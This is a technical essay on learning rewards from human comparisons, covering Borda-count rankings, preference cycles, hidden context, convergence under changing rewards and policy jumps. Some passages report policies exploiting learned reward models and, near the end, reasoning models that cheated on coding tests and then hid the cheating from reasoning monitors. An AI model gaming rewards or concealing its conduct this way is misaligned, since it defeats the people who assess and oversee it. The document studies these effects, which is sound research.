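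They also state that if the winning and losing responses come from two independent sources, given the prompt, the assumption holds exactly. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the winning source to its probability under the losing source. Some developers create the winning response by editing the losing one, which breaks this independence. The model may then fit badly, though dependent data can still happen to follow it.

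### The ranking by Borda count

If people compare all pairs equally often, the weights n(a, b) cancel, and a response's total wins are proportional to its Borda count, which is its average chance of beating the others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the fitted scores then rank the responses by Borda count. The theorem assumes uniformly random pairs, unlimited comparisons, and a model that can give each response any score.

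To finish the proof, let f(t) be the sum of σ(t − r(b)) over all responses b. By the matching condition, f(r(a)) equals the Borda count of a, with each response also treated as tying with itself. The function f is the same for every response and increases with t, so a response with a higher Borda count always gets a higher score.

Suppose three of five judges rank three answers A over B over C, and the other two rank them B over C over A. A wins a majority vote against either B or C, by three votes to two each time. The Borda totals are 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A, 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 for B and 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 for C, which puts B first. Solving the matching condition also puts B first, with scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

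| Pair | Judges who prefer the first answer | Share predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 42% |
| A and C | 60% | 78% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |

Each prediction is wrong by about 18 points, although every answer's total is right. Training against these scores converges to the best policy for this reward, which favours B. If the three answers are equally likely under the reference policy and beta is 0.1, that policy gives B about 95% of the time, even though three of the five judges prefer A to B.

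B's victory depends on C, which no judge ranks first. Without C, A wins the vote against B. Halpern and colleagues prove a more general version of the theorem, in which both responses in a pair come from some sampling distribution and the Borda count is the chance of beating a random draw from it. In the example, A's count minus B's is then 0.1 − 0.5c, where c is the share of C among the sampled answers. With the judges' preferences unchanged, B comes top if C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers, and A comes top if it makes up less.

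### A cycle, and the pairs people see

In the five-judge example, the majority at least has a consistent ranking. Now suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this cycle to show why no scores fit. To win two-thirds of the time, a response needs a lead of log 2, or 0.69. The three leads around the loop would have to add up to 2.08, but

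( r(A) − r(B) ) + ( r(B) − r(C) ) + ( r(C) − r(A) ) = 0

whatever the scores are. If people compare all three pairs equally often, each answer wins half its comparisons, so the three scores tie and the fit predicts 50% everywhere. The average loss is 0.693, while a model that knew the true chances would reach 0.637. No amount of data or computing power closes this gap as long as each answer has a single score. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on such gaps that grows with the square of the sum around the loop.

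Tied scores give no incentive to move the policy away from the reference policy, which is a defensible response to a perfect cycle. The outcome is worse when people compare only some of the pairs. If they compare A with B and B with C, but never C with A, the scores can match both results exactly, with A ahead of B by log 2 and B ahead of C by log 2. A then ranks first, and the model predicts that it beats C with probability 0.8, when the true probability is 1/3. If people compare only B with C and C with A, B ranks first instead.

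| Pairs that people compared | Top answer | Worst prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | Three-way tie | 1/2, when the truth is 2/3 |
| A–B and B–C | A | A beats C 80% of the time, when the truth is 33% |
| B–C and C–A | B | B beats A 80% of the time, when the truth is 33% |

When the data cover only two pairs, the model fits them perfectly, so a test set drawn from the same pairs would show no error. Adding a few comparisons of the missing pair does not correct the model. If C and A are compared a tenth as often as each of the other pairs, the model still ranks A first and gives it a 74% chance of being preferred to C.

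The training target therefore depends on which responses the developers sampled and how they paired them. The InstructGPT contractors ranked whole sets of responses. This compares every pair within a set once and so avoids the most uneven pairings, but the target still depends on which responses are in the set.

Coverage also matters when comparisons are consistent, because sparse comparisons leave some score differences poorly determined. Pukdee and colleagues measure how well a dataset determines the differences that matter in a given test, and call this its connectivity. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on general instruction-following. Models trained on SHP, the dataset with the highest connectivity, were 78.4% accurate. Those trained on HH-RLHF, which has about a fifth of SHP's connectivity, were 74.0% accurate, even though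 they separated the responses by wider margins. Models trained on data from the test's own domain did best, at 82.2%. Four datasets are a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides connectivity.

### Where the Borda theorem stops

Real reward models compute scores from features of the text rather than fitting a separate score for each response. Most prompts have only a few comparisons, so judgements about one prompt affect the scores for another. This sharing lets a reward model score responses that nobody has judged, but it also breaks guarantees that the Borda count would provide.

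Unanimity requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response should score higher. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem that a reward computed as a weighted sum of fixed features can violate this, under the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide class of similar losses. Rawat outlines a construction with two almost identical answers. In a linear model, a comparison's influence on the weights is proportional to the difference between the two answers' features, so a unanimous preference between these answers has hardly any influence, and other comparisons determine the weights. If those comparisons favour a feature of which the better answer has slightly less, the better answer gets the lower score. Later work extends the result to richer models, but these results are existence proofs and give no estimate of how often such violations occur.

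A more detailed representation is only a partial remedy. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss into a part due to responses the model cannot tell apart and a part due to preferences no scores can reproduce. A model that represents answers only by their length merges many different answers and averages away their cycles. A more detailed representation separates these answers, and the cycles reappear as errors the model cannot fit. In experiments with synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the first part of the loss fell and the second rose as the representation grew, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size.

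If the finer representation retains everything in the coarser one, an exact fit to it cannot have a higher total loss, because the extra detail can go unused. The minimum at an intermediate size in that last finding must therefore come from the fitting procedure or from restrictions on the scores. Cycles can explain why the second part rises, but they cannot by themselves make a smaller representation better overall.

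Holliday and colleagues note that direct preference optimisation produces probabilities that follow the Borda order if every judge gives a full ranking and the reference policy gives all responses equal probability. With an uneven reference policy, the order of the probabilities also depends on the sizes of the gaps between the fitted scores. The Borda theorem covers only the order of those scores, so it no longer guarantees the result.

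This produces behaviour that a voting rule based directly on Borda counts would not show. On one CoVal prompt, with the language model Mistral Nemo as the reference policy and beta at 0.1, adding a judge who ranked a response first cut that response's probability from 87% to 27%. This can happen only if the rest of the new judge's ranking raises a rival's score by more than that response's. The reference policy gave the response a probability of about one in a hundred trillion, so the result depended on small changes in very large ratios.

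Such reversals occurred in about 14–20% of the CoVal cases where one judge could make a noticeable difference at this beta. Those cases are a minority of the dataset, and the reversals were negligible with an equal reference policy. Holliday and colleagues also trained real models on the same rankings and reproduced nearly all of the predicted reversals. But for every value of beta, a response's probability never falls when an existing judge moves it up in their ranking.

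### Three cases of context

Contradictory judgements were often made in different contexts. The effect of pooling them depends on whether the developers record the context and on how long each context lasts.

If developers record the context and give it to both the reward model and the policy, it becomes part of the state. The mean reward once again depends only on the state and the action, and the classical theorems apply to the enlarged task. In the five-judge example, a system told which group each person belongs to could give A to three people and B to two, and nobody would have to compromise. The policy needs the context as an input during deployment as well as training, and every context needs enough data. Recording the context does not help if one person has cyclic preferences within a single context.

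In the second case, the context is hidden but drawn afresh for each judgement, as when each judgement comes from a random member of a fixed pool. Numerical ratings then average out to the pool's mean rating, as before. With comparisons, Siththaranjan and colleagues show that reward learning in effect replaces each judge's utility for a response with its percentile among that judge's utilities for all responses, then averages these percentiles across judges to give the Borda count. A large improvement in utility can therefore count the same as a small one if both move a response past the same number of alternatives.

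Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and find information about a grant for poorer students a slight nuisance, worth −1, while the other 20% value it at +10. Mentioning the grant is therefore worth +1.2 on average. But in a direct comparison, 80% of users prefer the answer that omits it, so a chatbot trained on such comparisons will leave it out.

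The Borda ranking agrees with the ranking by average utility when the hidden context adds independent random variation with the same distribution to each response's utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this under a mild condition on the distribution, which normal and uniform distributions satisfy. When the distribution differs between responses, the two rankings can disagree, even if a majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility. In their counterexample with three responses, the first has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Its average of 6 is the highest, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. The second response has an average of only 2.8 but a higher Borda count, because it beats the third 90% of the time.

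No algorithm can recover the average from comparisons alone. Suppose option a is worth 0 to everyone, while b is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half. In a second population, b is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half. Both populations split evenly between a and b, but b is better on average in the first and worse in the second. Any method that receives only these votes must return the same answer for both populations, so it is wrong about one of them.

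In the third case, the hidden context persists through an episode, as when the same person stays for a whole conversation. For example, a chatbot's visible state might show only whether it is answering a first or a second question. Half the users like brief answers and half like detailed ones. An answer of the length the user likes earns 1, while one of the wrong length earns 0 and the user leaves. The reward for a brief second answer is then not a function of the visible state, because its mean depends on which users stayed after the first.

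Suppose the learner explores by giving a brief first answer 90% of the time. Then 90% of the people who ask a second question like brief answers, and the Q-learning entries for that question converge to 0.9 for "brief" and 0.1 for "detailed". If the learner instead gives a detailed first answer 90% of the time, the entries converge to 0.1 for "brief" and 0.9 for "detailed", so which answer has the higher value depends on how the learner explores.

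The errors also spread backwards to earlier answers. With gamma at 0.9 and exploration that mostly tries brief answers, the brief and detailed first answers both get an entry of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.905. But a detailed first answer followed by the recommended brief one earns only 0.5 on average, since everyone who stayed wanted detail. Repeating the successful length earns 0.95. Adding the previous answer to the state solves the problem here, because a user who has stayed must have liked it. In general, the state needs enough history to make the hidden context irrelevant, which may be a lot. The one-step chatbot set-up avoids this difficulty.

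### Is the Borda count a fair compromise?

In the five-judge example, B is a reasonable choice because every judge ranks it first or second, whereas two of them rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over narrower majorities and penalising responses that polarise people. A company with one chatbot for everyone may want that. Any method that produces a single ranking has to resolve disagreements somehow, and the Borda count at least uses the size of each majority.

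Critics object that the rule can favour bland, broadly acceptable responses over distinctive ones that many people love and others dislike. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds the older complaint that the rule may reject an option that beats every other one head to head, as it rejects A for B.

The compromise also depends on the pool of responses. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and in the five-judge example, enough paraphrases of C to raise its share of the sample above a fifth would make B win instead of A. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that standard Bradley-Terry training is sensitive to such near-duplicates, and they propose a remedy that gives less weight to responses similar to many others. Developers have to choose how to measure that similarity.

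Judges can also exploit the rule. If the three who prefer A falsely rank B last, reporting A over C over B, the Borda totals become 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, so A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Paid contractors may not care enough to do so, but users who want to influence a product might.

Rules other than Borda are available. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace split votes with the majority verdict before fitting. Doing so ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win (the Copeland rule). In the five-judge example, this preprocessing step reverses the result and puts A on top. *Differential Voting* (2026) constructs loss functions that correspond to different voting rules. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that award points for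 each place in a ranking, only Borda can work from pairwise vote shares alone.

Halpern and colleagues bound how far the Borda winner's average utility can fall below the best policy's in the worst case, assuming that judges' utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each judge follows the Bradley-Terry model. Let η measure how sharply a judge's choices respond to differences in utility. For large η, the best policy's average utility can be about η times the Borda winner's, and the ratio is never more than the order of η². No method that gets one comparison per judge can guarantee a ratio below about η/2, so some of the loss is due to the data rather than the Borda rule. The minimax winner, a policy defined by a game between policies, does attain η/2.

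The case for Borda as a compromise is strongest when someone has chosen the options deliberately and people have compared all of them. In chatbot training, an earlier model usually generates the options, and the reward model only approximates the Borda ranking. Most people may still find the result acceptable, but the theorem alone is not a reason to think they will.

### Keeping more than one score

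Instead of forcing conflicting judgements into one number, a model can keep a distribution of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and the chance that a beats b is

Φ( ( μ(a) − μ(b) ) / √( s(a)² + s(b)² ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In another, the network spreads probability over ten possible scores. The spread represents disagreement caused by hidden context, so it need not shrink as data accumulate.

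They tested both versions on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The prompts revealed which criterion applied, so the researchers used GPT-3.5 to relabel half the data by the opposite criterion. They then measured how much of the variation in scores the visible text explained. For the normal version, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The drop on the combined data showed that the model had detected the hidden criterion without any labels for it.

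The researchers also collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one.

| Reward model trained on the combined data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
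| Normal distribution, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten-value distribution, mean score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten-value distribution, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the 1st percentile of the distribution, so it is low whenever the response might do badly on some criterion. The improvement comes from using this score, since the mean scores did worse than the ordinary reward model. These figures describe how the reward models score responses, and the researchers did not train chatbots against those models.

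A distribution for each response also doesn't record who prefers what. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, point out that this matters when the same person experiences several states in a row. Suppose states A and B are each worth 1 to one group and 0 to another, while C is worth 0 to the first group and 1 to the second. If the groups are equally large, all three states have the same distribution of values. But a path through A and B gives one group 2 and the other nothing, whereas a path through B and C gives each group 1. Telling the paths apart requires a complete reward function for each group.

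Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues therefore learn a set of reward functions or policies. Their algorithm starts with random candidates and goes through the recorded preferences in a random order, discarding the candidates that fail each one unless all the remaining candidates fail it. It repeats this with new orders, makes small random changes to the survivors and starts again with them. Earlier preferences take priority, so different orders favour different groups. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, without noise, the best policy for each group belongs to the set that this kind of method is designed to find. The set may also include policies that no group wants, and with noisy data a mistaken judgement can look like the view of a separate group.

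Three equally weighted reward functions can reproduce the two-thirds cycle exactly if one ranks A over B over C, another ranks B over C over A, and the third ranks C over A over B. A then beats B in two of the three, as B does C and C does A. Consistent judges can't produce a cycle in which all three preferences hold more than two-thirds of the time, because any single ranking agrees with at most two of them. If each preference held 80% of the time, some judges would have to be inconsistent themselves. Halpern and colleagues describe a method for fitting a small set of reward functions whose combined votes match the observed ones.

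*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) splits each match-up into a difference in scores and a cyclic remainder. This describes a cycle without attributing it to groups of judges, but does not by itself determine which response a policy should give.

Matching the pairwise votes does not always reveal the groups of judges behind them. Suppose half the judges rank A over B over C and the other half rank C over B over A. Every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank B over A over C and half rank C over A over B, but now everyone places A in the middle instead of B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general result that pairwise preferences cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses.

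That result depends largely on whether the data link comparisons made by the same person. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain structural assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole distribution of types. Linked answers help, for example, when each judge answers the same question twice. An indifferent pool and a sharply divided one can both split evenly on the first vote, but on the second the indifferent judges contradict themselves half the time, while the divided ones repeat their answers. Developers who discard annotator identities before training lose this information.

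Training a policy against each reward function in a set raises no new convergence problem, but the developers still have to decide which policy each user gets. Choosing one at random preserves the division of opinion across many conversations, but gives some users answers they dislike. Letting users state their preferences avoids this and records context that was previously hidden.

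## When the reward changes during training

The guarantees for a frozen reward model stop applying when developers update it. They may add new comparisons, or refit the old ones from a different random starting point, which changes the scores wherever the data are thin. The judges' standards may also drift. In each case, the learner's reward at step t comes from a function r_t that can differ from the one before. (Changes that the policy itself causes fit this description too, but they raise further problems.)

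### Contractions towards different fixed points

The Bellman operator T_t with reward r_t is still a contraction with factor gamma, because the reward cancels when we subtract the operator's outputs for two Q-tables. But the Q-learning convergence proof also requires the correct table, which is the operator's fixed point, to stay the same while the learner approaches it. When the reward changes, each operator has its own fixed point. Successive steps then bring the learner's table closer to different fixed points, and there may be no single table that it approaches throughout training.

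One might still expect the values to end up somewhere among the fixed points, since every step pulls towards one of them. Csáji and Monostori give a counterexample with two operations on a single number v:

k_a(v) = 1 + 0.9 × |v − 1|

k_b(v) = −1 − 0.9 × |v + 1|

The functions k_a(v) = 1.9 − 0.9v and k_b(v) = −1.9 − 0.9v are both contractions with factor 0.9, and their fixed points are 1 and −1 respectively. Each function cuts the distance to its own fixed point by 10% but lands on the opposite side of it. Starting from 0, applying k_a alone gives 1.9, 0.19, 1.729 and so on, which approaches 1. Alternating k_a and k_b from the same start gives 1.9, −3.61, 5.149, −6.534, 7.781 and so on. At the second step, for example, k_b moves v from 2.9 above −1 to 2.61 below it.

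Every switch to the other fixed point adds 2 to the distance, and the operation then removes 10% of the total. Once the distance is large enough, that 10% is more than the added 2, so the swings cannot grow forever. They approach 19 and −19, which are each 18 away from the nearest fixed point. Csáji and Monostori prove a general limit for alternating contractions, which is 36 here. If v is further out than that, the next step brings it closer.

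Bellman operators never reverse values in this way, because raising the value of a next state cannot lower the value of the current one. But alternating between operators can still push values outside the range between their fixed points. For example, a task might have two states and no choices, with the system moving to the other state at every step. One reward function gives 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and another does the opposite. With gamma at 0.9, either reward function alone gives one state a value of 5.26 and the other 4.74. If the developers swap the reward functions after every round of value iteration, the two values approach 10 and 0, switching between the states each round. This happens because each round updates the state that receives 1 using the value of the state that received 1 in the previous round.

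The learner prevents this if it takes small steps, moving only a fraction α of the way from v to the result of each operation, as Q-learning does with its targets. In the example with k_a and k_b, the swings then settle at size 1.9α / (2 − 1.9α).

| Step size α | Largest and smallest v in the long run |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±19 |
| 0.5 | ±0.90 |
| 0.1 | ±0.10 |
| 0.01 | ±0.01 |

With a small α, v barely moves before the other operation takes over, so over two steps it roughly follows the average of the two operations. Between −1 and 1, that average is −0.9v, a contraction with its fixed point at 0. In the two-state task, small steps similarly bring both values close to 5, the correct value for the average of the two rewards. Csáji and Monostori also simulated gentler operations with random noise and a learning rate, first alternating between two fixed points and then among six, and the values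 stayed close to the fixed points.

### How far bounded changes can push the values

The first theorems of this kind concerned changes in the environment. Szita, Takács and Lőrincz (2002), in *ε-MDPs: Learning in Varying Environments*, let the transition probabilities vary within a bound ε around those of a base problem, while the mean reward stayed fixed. Their proof compares the next state that the learner actually reaches with the one it would have reached in the base problem. The two can be drawn together so that they coincide with probability at least 1 − ε. When they differ, the target is wrong by at most gamma × M, where M is the gap between the highest and lowest correct values in the base problem. The average disturbance is therefore at most gamma × M × ε, and Q-learning's values end up within

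2 × gamma × M × ε / (1 − gamma)

of the correct ones. With gamma at 0.9 and M at 10, that is 180ε.

Csáji and Monostori allow the reward to vary as well. Suppose the transitions are fixed and every r_t, from some point on, stays within delta of a base reward. Larger deviations before that point do no lasting harm. The fixed points then lie within delta / (1 − gamma) of the base values, and Q-learning with the usual step sizes ends up, with probability 1, within

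4 × delta / (1 − gamma)²

of the base values. With gamma at 0.9, this radius is 400 delta. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, all values lie between 0 and 10, so the guarantee is empty once delta reaches 0.025. A reward model whose scores wobble by a fortieth of the scale already gets nothing from this theorem.

The bound is so loose partly because it covers much more than changing rewards. Its proof uses only the distance between the fixed points, so it also has to allow for operations such as k_a and k_b, which have nearby fixed points but turn the same input into very different outputs. Two Bellman operators that differ only in their rewards can never disagree by more than the rewards do. For full rounds of value iteration, this gives

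new distance from the base values ≤ gamma × old distance + delta

so the distance settles at or below delta / (1 − gamma), or 10 delta. The two-state task reaches this limit. Both of its rewards lie within 0.5 of a base reward that pays 0.5 everywhere, the base values are 5, and the table ends up 5 away from them.

Noisy Q-learning also has a smaller radius than 400 delta. Csáji and Monostori build on a more general theorem by Szita and colleagues. Applied directly to a changing reward, that theorem gives a radius of 2 × delta / (1 − gamma), or 20 delta. A delta of 0.025 therefore shifts the values by at most 0.5, which is 5% of their range. This bound becomes uninformative only when delta reaches 0.5. A delta that large places no restriction on the reward, since every number between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the middle.

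Csáji and Monostori also tested a close relative of Q-learning on 1,000 random grid worlds, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 100 for hitting a mine and a penalty of 5 for every other step. With fixed rewards, the learner averaged 55.5 per episode. Random shifts of up to 20 in the rewards reduced this to 52.5, and shifts of up to 50 reduced it to 42.7. Changes to the transitions had a larger effect: when the chance of a random move varied between 0 and 50%, the average fell to 16.7. The experiment drew a new shift at every step, so the changes in reward largely averaged out like ordinary noise. This is an easier case than a judge whose standards move in one direction for a month.

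### Rewards that keep drifting

A reward that drifts steadily may not stay near any base reward. In that case it is more useful to ask how far the learner lags behind the current correct values. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound for a learner that does one full round of value iteration after each change. If the reward changes by at most c per round, the correct values move by at most c / (1 − gamma), and

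new lag ≤ gamma × old lag + c / (1 − gamma)

The lag therefore settles at or below c / (1 − gamma)², which is 100c when gamma is 0.9. Suppose there is a single state and a single action, and the reward rises from 0 to 1 in 1,000 rounds, by 0.001 each round. The correct value rises by 0.01 per round, and the learner's estimate stays 0.1 behind it, or ten rounds out of date. The bounded-change theorems would give no guarantee here, because the reward moves as far as 0.5 from its midpoint over the whole period.

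With noisy feedback, the learner can't take full steps, and no step size is best for both following changes quickly and averaging out noise. Suppose a judge approves of an answer 20% of the time for the first 1,000 judgements and 80% of the time after that. With step sizes of 1/n, which weight all judgements equally, the entry for that answer takes another 9,000 judgements to reach 0.74. With a constant step size of 0.1, it gets there after about 22, but then keeps fluctuating around 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The classical proof requires shrinking steps, which make the learner slow to adjust to a change.

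Learning usually doesn't need to restart after a sudden change, since a small change in reward leaves the old values nearly right. Csáji and Monostori used Q-learning to schedule jobs on 20 machines, then broke one partway through. Continuing from the outdated values worked much better than relearning from scratch.

### When the changes die out

If r_t converges to a limit, delta can be made arbitrarily small by considering only late enough steps. The radius shrinks to zero with delta, so Q-learning converges exactly to the correct values for the limiting reward. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) proves a similar result for a learner whose rewards and transitions both have small errors that shrink to zero.

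A reward model's scores may never settle, even if each change is smaller than the last. When developers refit the model on all the comparisons collected so far, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so later refits tend to change the scores less. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so if the judges' preferences keep changing, the scores can move back and forth forever, though more and more slowly. The scores do settle if the judges come from a fixed pool and the responses from a fixed source, because more data then only makes the same fit more precise.

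Under some conditions, the policy can train while the reward model is still learning, as long as the reward model learns much faster. The general argument goes back to a 1997 paper by Vivek Borkar. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a version that suits reinforcement learning better. In this version, two sets of parameters affect each other, and the ratio of the slower set's step size to the faster set's shrinks to zero. For instance, at update n the reward model might use a step size of 1/n^0.6 and the policy a step size of 1/n. The policy's step size would then be 6% of the reward model's after 1,000 updates and 0.4% after a million.

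The policy then hardly moves on the time scale of the reward model, so the reward model settles on the best fit for the current policy. The policy, in turn, moves as if it were training against a fully fitted reward model. If this slower movement has a single resting point that attracts the policy from everywhere, then with probability 1 the policy converges to that point and the reward model converges to the best fit for it. Borkar's proof assumed that the noise is independent and the parameters stay bounded. Mahadevan and colleagues prove boundedness from other assumptions and allow each sample to depend on the one before, as it does when an agent moves through a series of states.

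Their theorem covers pairs of updates in general, so anyone who applies it to human feedback has to check its conditions. A table of Bradley-Terry scores with a small penalty on large scores meets the first condition because it has exactly one best fit. If the compared responses come from a fixed source, this fit doesn't depend on the policy, and the policy is in effect trained against a frozen reward model. If they come from the latest policy, the fit can change with the policy even when people's preferences stay the same, because Borda counts depend on the pool of responses. The policy updates may then have several resting points or none. Neural networks usually have many good fits, so for language models the argument gives a reason to let the reward model learn faster than the policy but doesn't guarantee convergence.

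Developers can also reverse the roles, holding the reward nearly still while the policy catches up. Retraining the policy fully after each refit of the reward comes close to this. The theorem then requires the best policy to change at most in proportion to the change in the reward, which isn't true without a KL penalty.

### Close values, different policies

All the bounds so far are on values. Xu (2025) finds in *The Policy Cliff* that a small change in the reward can abruptly change the best policy itself.

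Suppose actions A and B are tied for best in some state, and the policy always chooses A. Then the value of B rises by a tiny amount h, while all other values stay the same. By the Bellman equation, the reward that produces these new values is each action's value minus gamma times the expected value of the best next action. Xu shows that this reward differs from the original by at most (1 + gamma) × h. But B is now the only best action, so the policy has to switch completely from A to B, however small h is. Breaking ties at random doesn't prevent large changes in the policy. If the policy chooses evenly among ten tied actions and one of them gains a slight lead, 90% of the probability has to move to that action.

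The policy is stable when one action is clearly best. A reward change of at most e moves each action's value by at most e / (1 − gamma), so it can shrink the gap between two actions' values by at most twice that amount. With gamma at 0.9, an action that leads by 0.1 stays best under any reward change below 0.005. In a one-step problem, the threshold for the same lead is 0.05.

The theorem describes an exact tie between two outputs of a neural network, which is unlikely, but near-ties have nearly the same effect. Xu argues that near-ties are common in language because many different answers to a question are about equally good. Switching between such answers lowers the reward very little, but users may notice the change, for instance if a chatbot that used to reply in plain text starts replying in a structured data format.

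Because of jumps like this, one of the first two claims about convergence can hold without the other. Suppose A always has a reward of 0.5, while B's reward after the nth refit is 0.5 + 1/n when n is even and 0.5 − 1/n when n is odd. The rewards and values converge, but the best action changes at every refit. If the policy is updated to the best action after each refit, it never stops switching between A and B, even though every policy in the sequence is optimal for the limiting reward, under which A and B are tied.

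Xu applies the theory to published experiments in which reasoning models learned to cheat on coding tests. When the researchers penalized signs of cheating in the model's written reasoning, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Xu interprets this as a jump between policies but concedes that the size of the change in reward is unknown. The experiment is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it, because a large change in reward can change the best policy even if the policy varies continuously with the reward.

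With a KL penalty, the optimal policy changes continuously with the reward instead of jumping. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exact solution of the penalised problem shifts the log ratio of two responses' probabilities, relative to the reference policy, by their difference in reward divided by beta, the penalty's weight. If the reference policy gives both responses the same probability, and a refit turns a deficit of 0.01 for one of them into a lead of 0.01, the log ratio of its probability to the other's moves from −0.01/beta to 0.01/beta.

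| KL penalty, beta | Its share before the refit | Its share after the refit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.005% | 99.995% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 52.5% |

The penalty makes the best policy a continuous function of the reward for every positive beta, but when the penalty is weak, a small change in the reward can still cause a large change in the best policy.

For tasks with many steps, Xu proves a bound for a related method that rewards the policy for randomness. If no reward changes by more than e, the share of probability that moves in any state is at most

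e / (2 × beta × (1 − gamma))

with beta here as the weight on randomness. The same bound holds for the KL penalty, because that penalty equals a bonus for randomness plus an extra reward of beta × log π_ref, and the extra reward does not change when the reward model does. With gamma at 0.9 and beta at 0.1, a reward change of 0.001 can move at most 5% of the probability. This is the proportional response that the two-speed argument needs. In exchange, the policy keeps giving some probability to responses that it would drop if it simply maximised the reward.

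### From policy gradients to relabelling

When Christiano and colleagues trained deep networks on human feedback in 2017, they chose policy gradient methods because their learned reward kept changing. They still had to adjust the method they used for simulated robots, trust region policy optimisation, which relies on limiting how far the policy moves in each update to keep it exploring. If the reward changes after the policy has stopped exploring, the policy may never try the actions that have become better, so they changed the bonus for randomness in the policy. They also rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread, which removes any shift in their overall level between refits of the reward model.

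They updated the reward during training because, in their experiments, collecting feedback throughout improved performance and stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Freezing the reward model gives the optimiser a fixed target, but it also leaves the model's errors uncorrected, so the policy can keep learning to exploit them.

Policy gradient methods can handle a changing reward because they usually learn only from actions taken by the current policy. The current reward model scores those actions, the algorithm updates the policy, and the data is discarded. Each update therefore moves the policy in a direction that increases the latest reward, although the proof that repeated updates converge no longer applies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that various later projects used these methods successfully without modifying them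 for a changing reward.

Discarding data is wasteful when a robot has to produce them. Methods descended from Q-learning store past states, actions, rewards and next states in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. When the reward model changes during training, the buffer fills with rewards from obsolete models. Suppose ten successive models score an action 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the buffer holds equally many records from each. The average stored reward for that action is then 0.55, although the current model scores it 1.

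*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solves this by relabelling past rewards. The agent first explores without any feedback, so that the first clips shown to the teacher are varied enough to be worth comparing. From then on, the teacher regularly compares pairs of clips. After each round, the algorithm refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, replaces every reward in the buffer with the new model's score, and continues training. According to the survey, an earlier version of relabelling appeared in a 2018 paper by Ibarz and colleagues.

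Relabelling restores the classical set-up between refits, because the same reward function scores all the data and the Bellman operator has one fixed point until the next refit. The learner's value estimates are still based on the old reward at first, but each round of Bellman updates multiplies their maximum error by at most gamma. Lee and colleagues use neural networks, so they do not have this guarantee. Relabelling depends on having a reward model, because a human trainer could not rescore a million old actions.

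### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Many developers of language models now avoid the problem where they can. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan et al., 2025) describes a shift since the first reasoning models towards tasks such as mathematics, where a fixed rule can check the answer. For tasks that need human judgement, developers still usually freeze the reward model within each round and refit it between rounds.

Some methods train the policy and the reward model together. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between them, training the policy against a fixed reward model and then training the reward model on responses from the fixed policy. Each stage has a fixed target, but that alone doesn't show that the whole process converges. Cooper instead updates the reward model at every training step to stop the policy from exploiting it. For each maths question, it takes a response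 that a rule-based checker accepts, has another language model turn it into a wrong answer, and trains the reward model to score the original above the altered version. On a benchmark, 96% of the responses the checker accepted were correct, though it recognised only 63% of the correct ones. Hong and colleagues report that Cooper reduced exploitation and, for one small model, raised average accuracy by 0.54%.

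Cooper's reward changes during training, but every update pushes it towards the same standard, which is whether the answer is correct. This gives the reward a natural limit to approach, which drifting human preferences do not provide.

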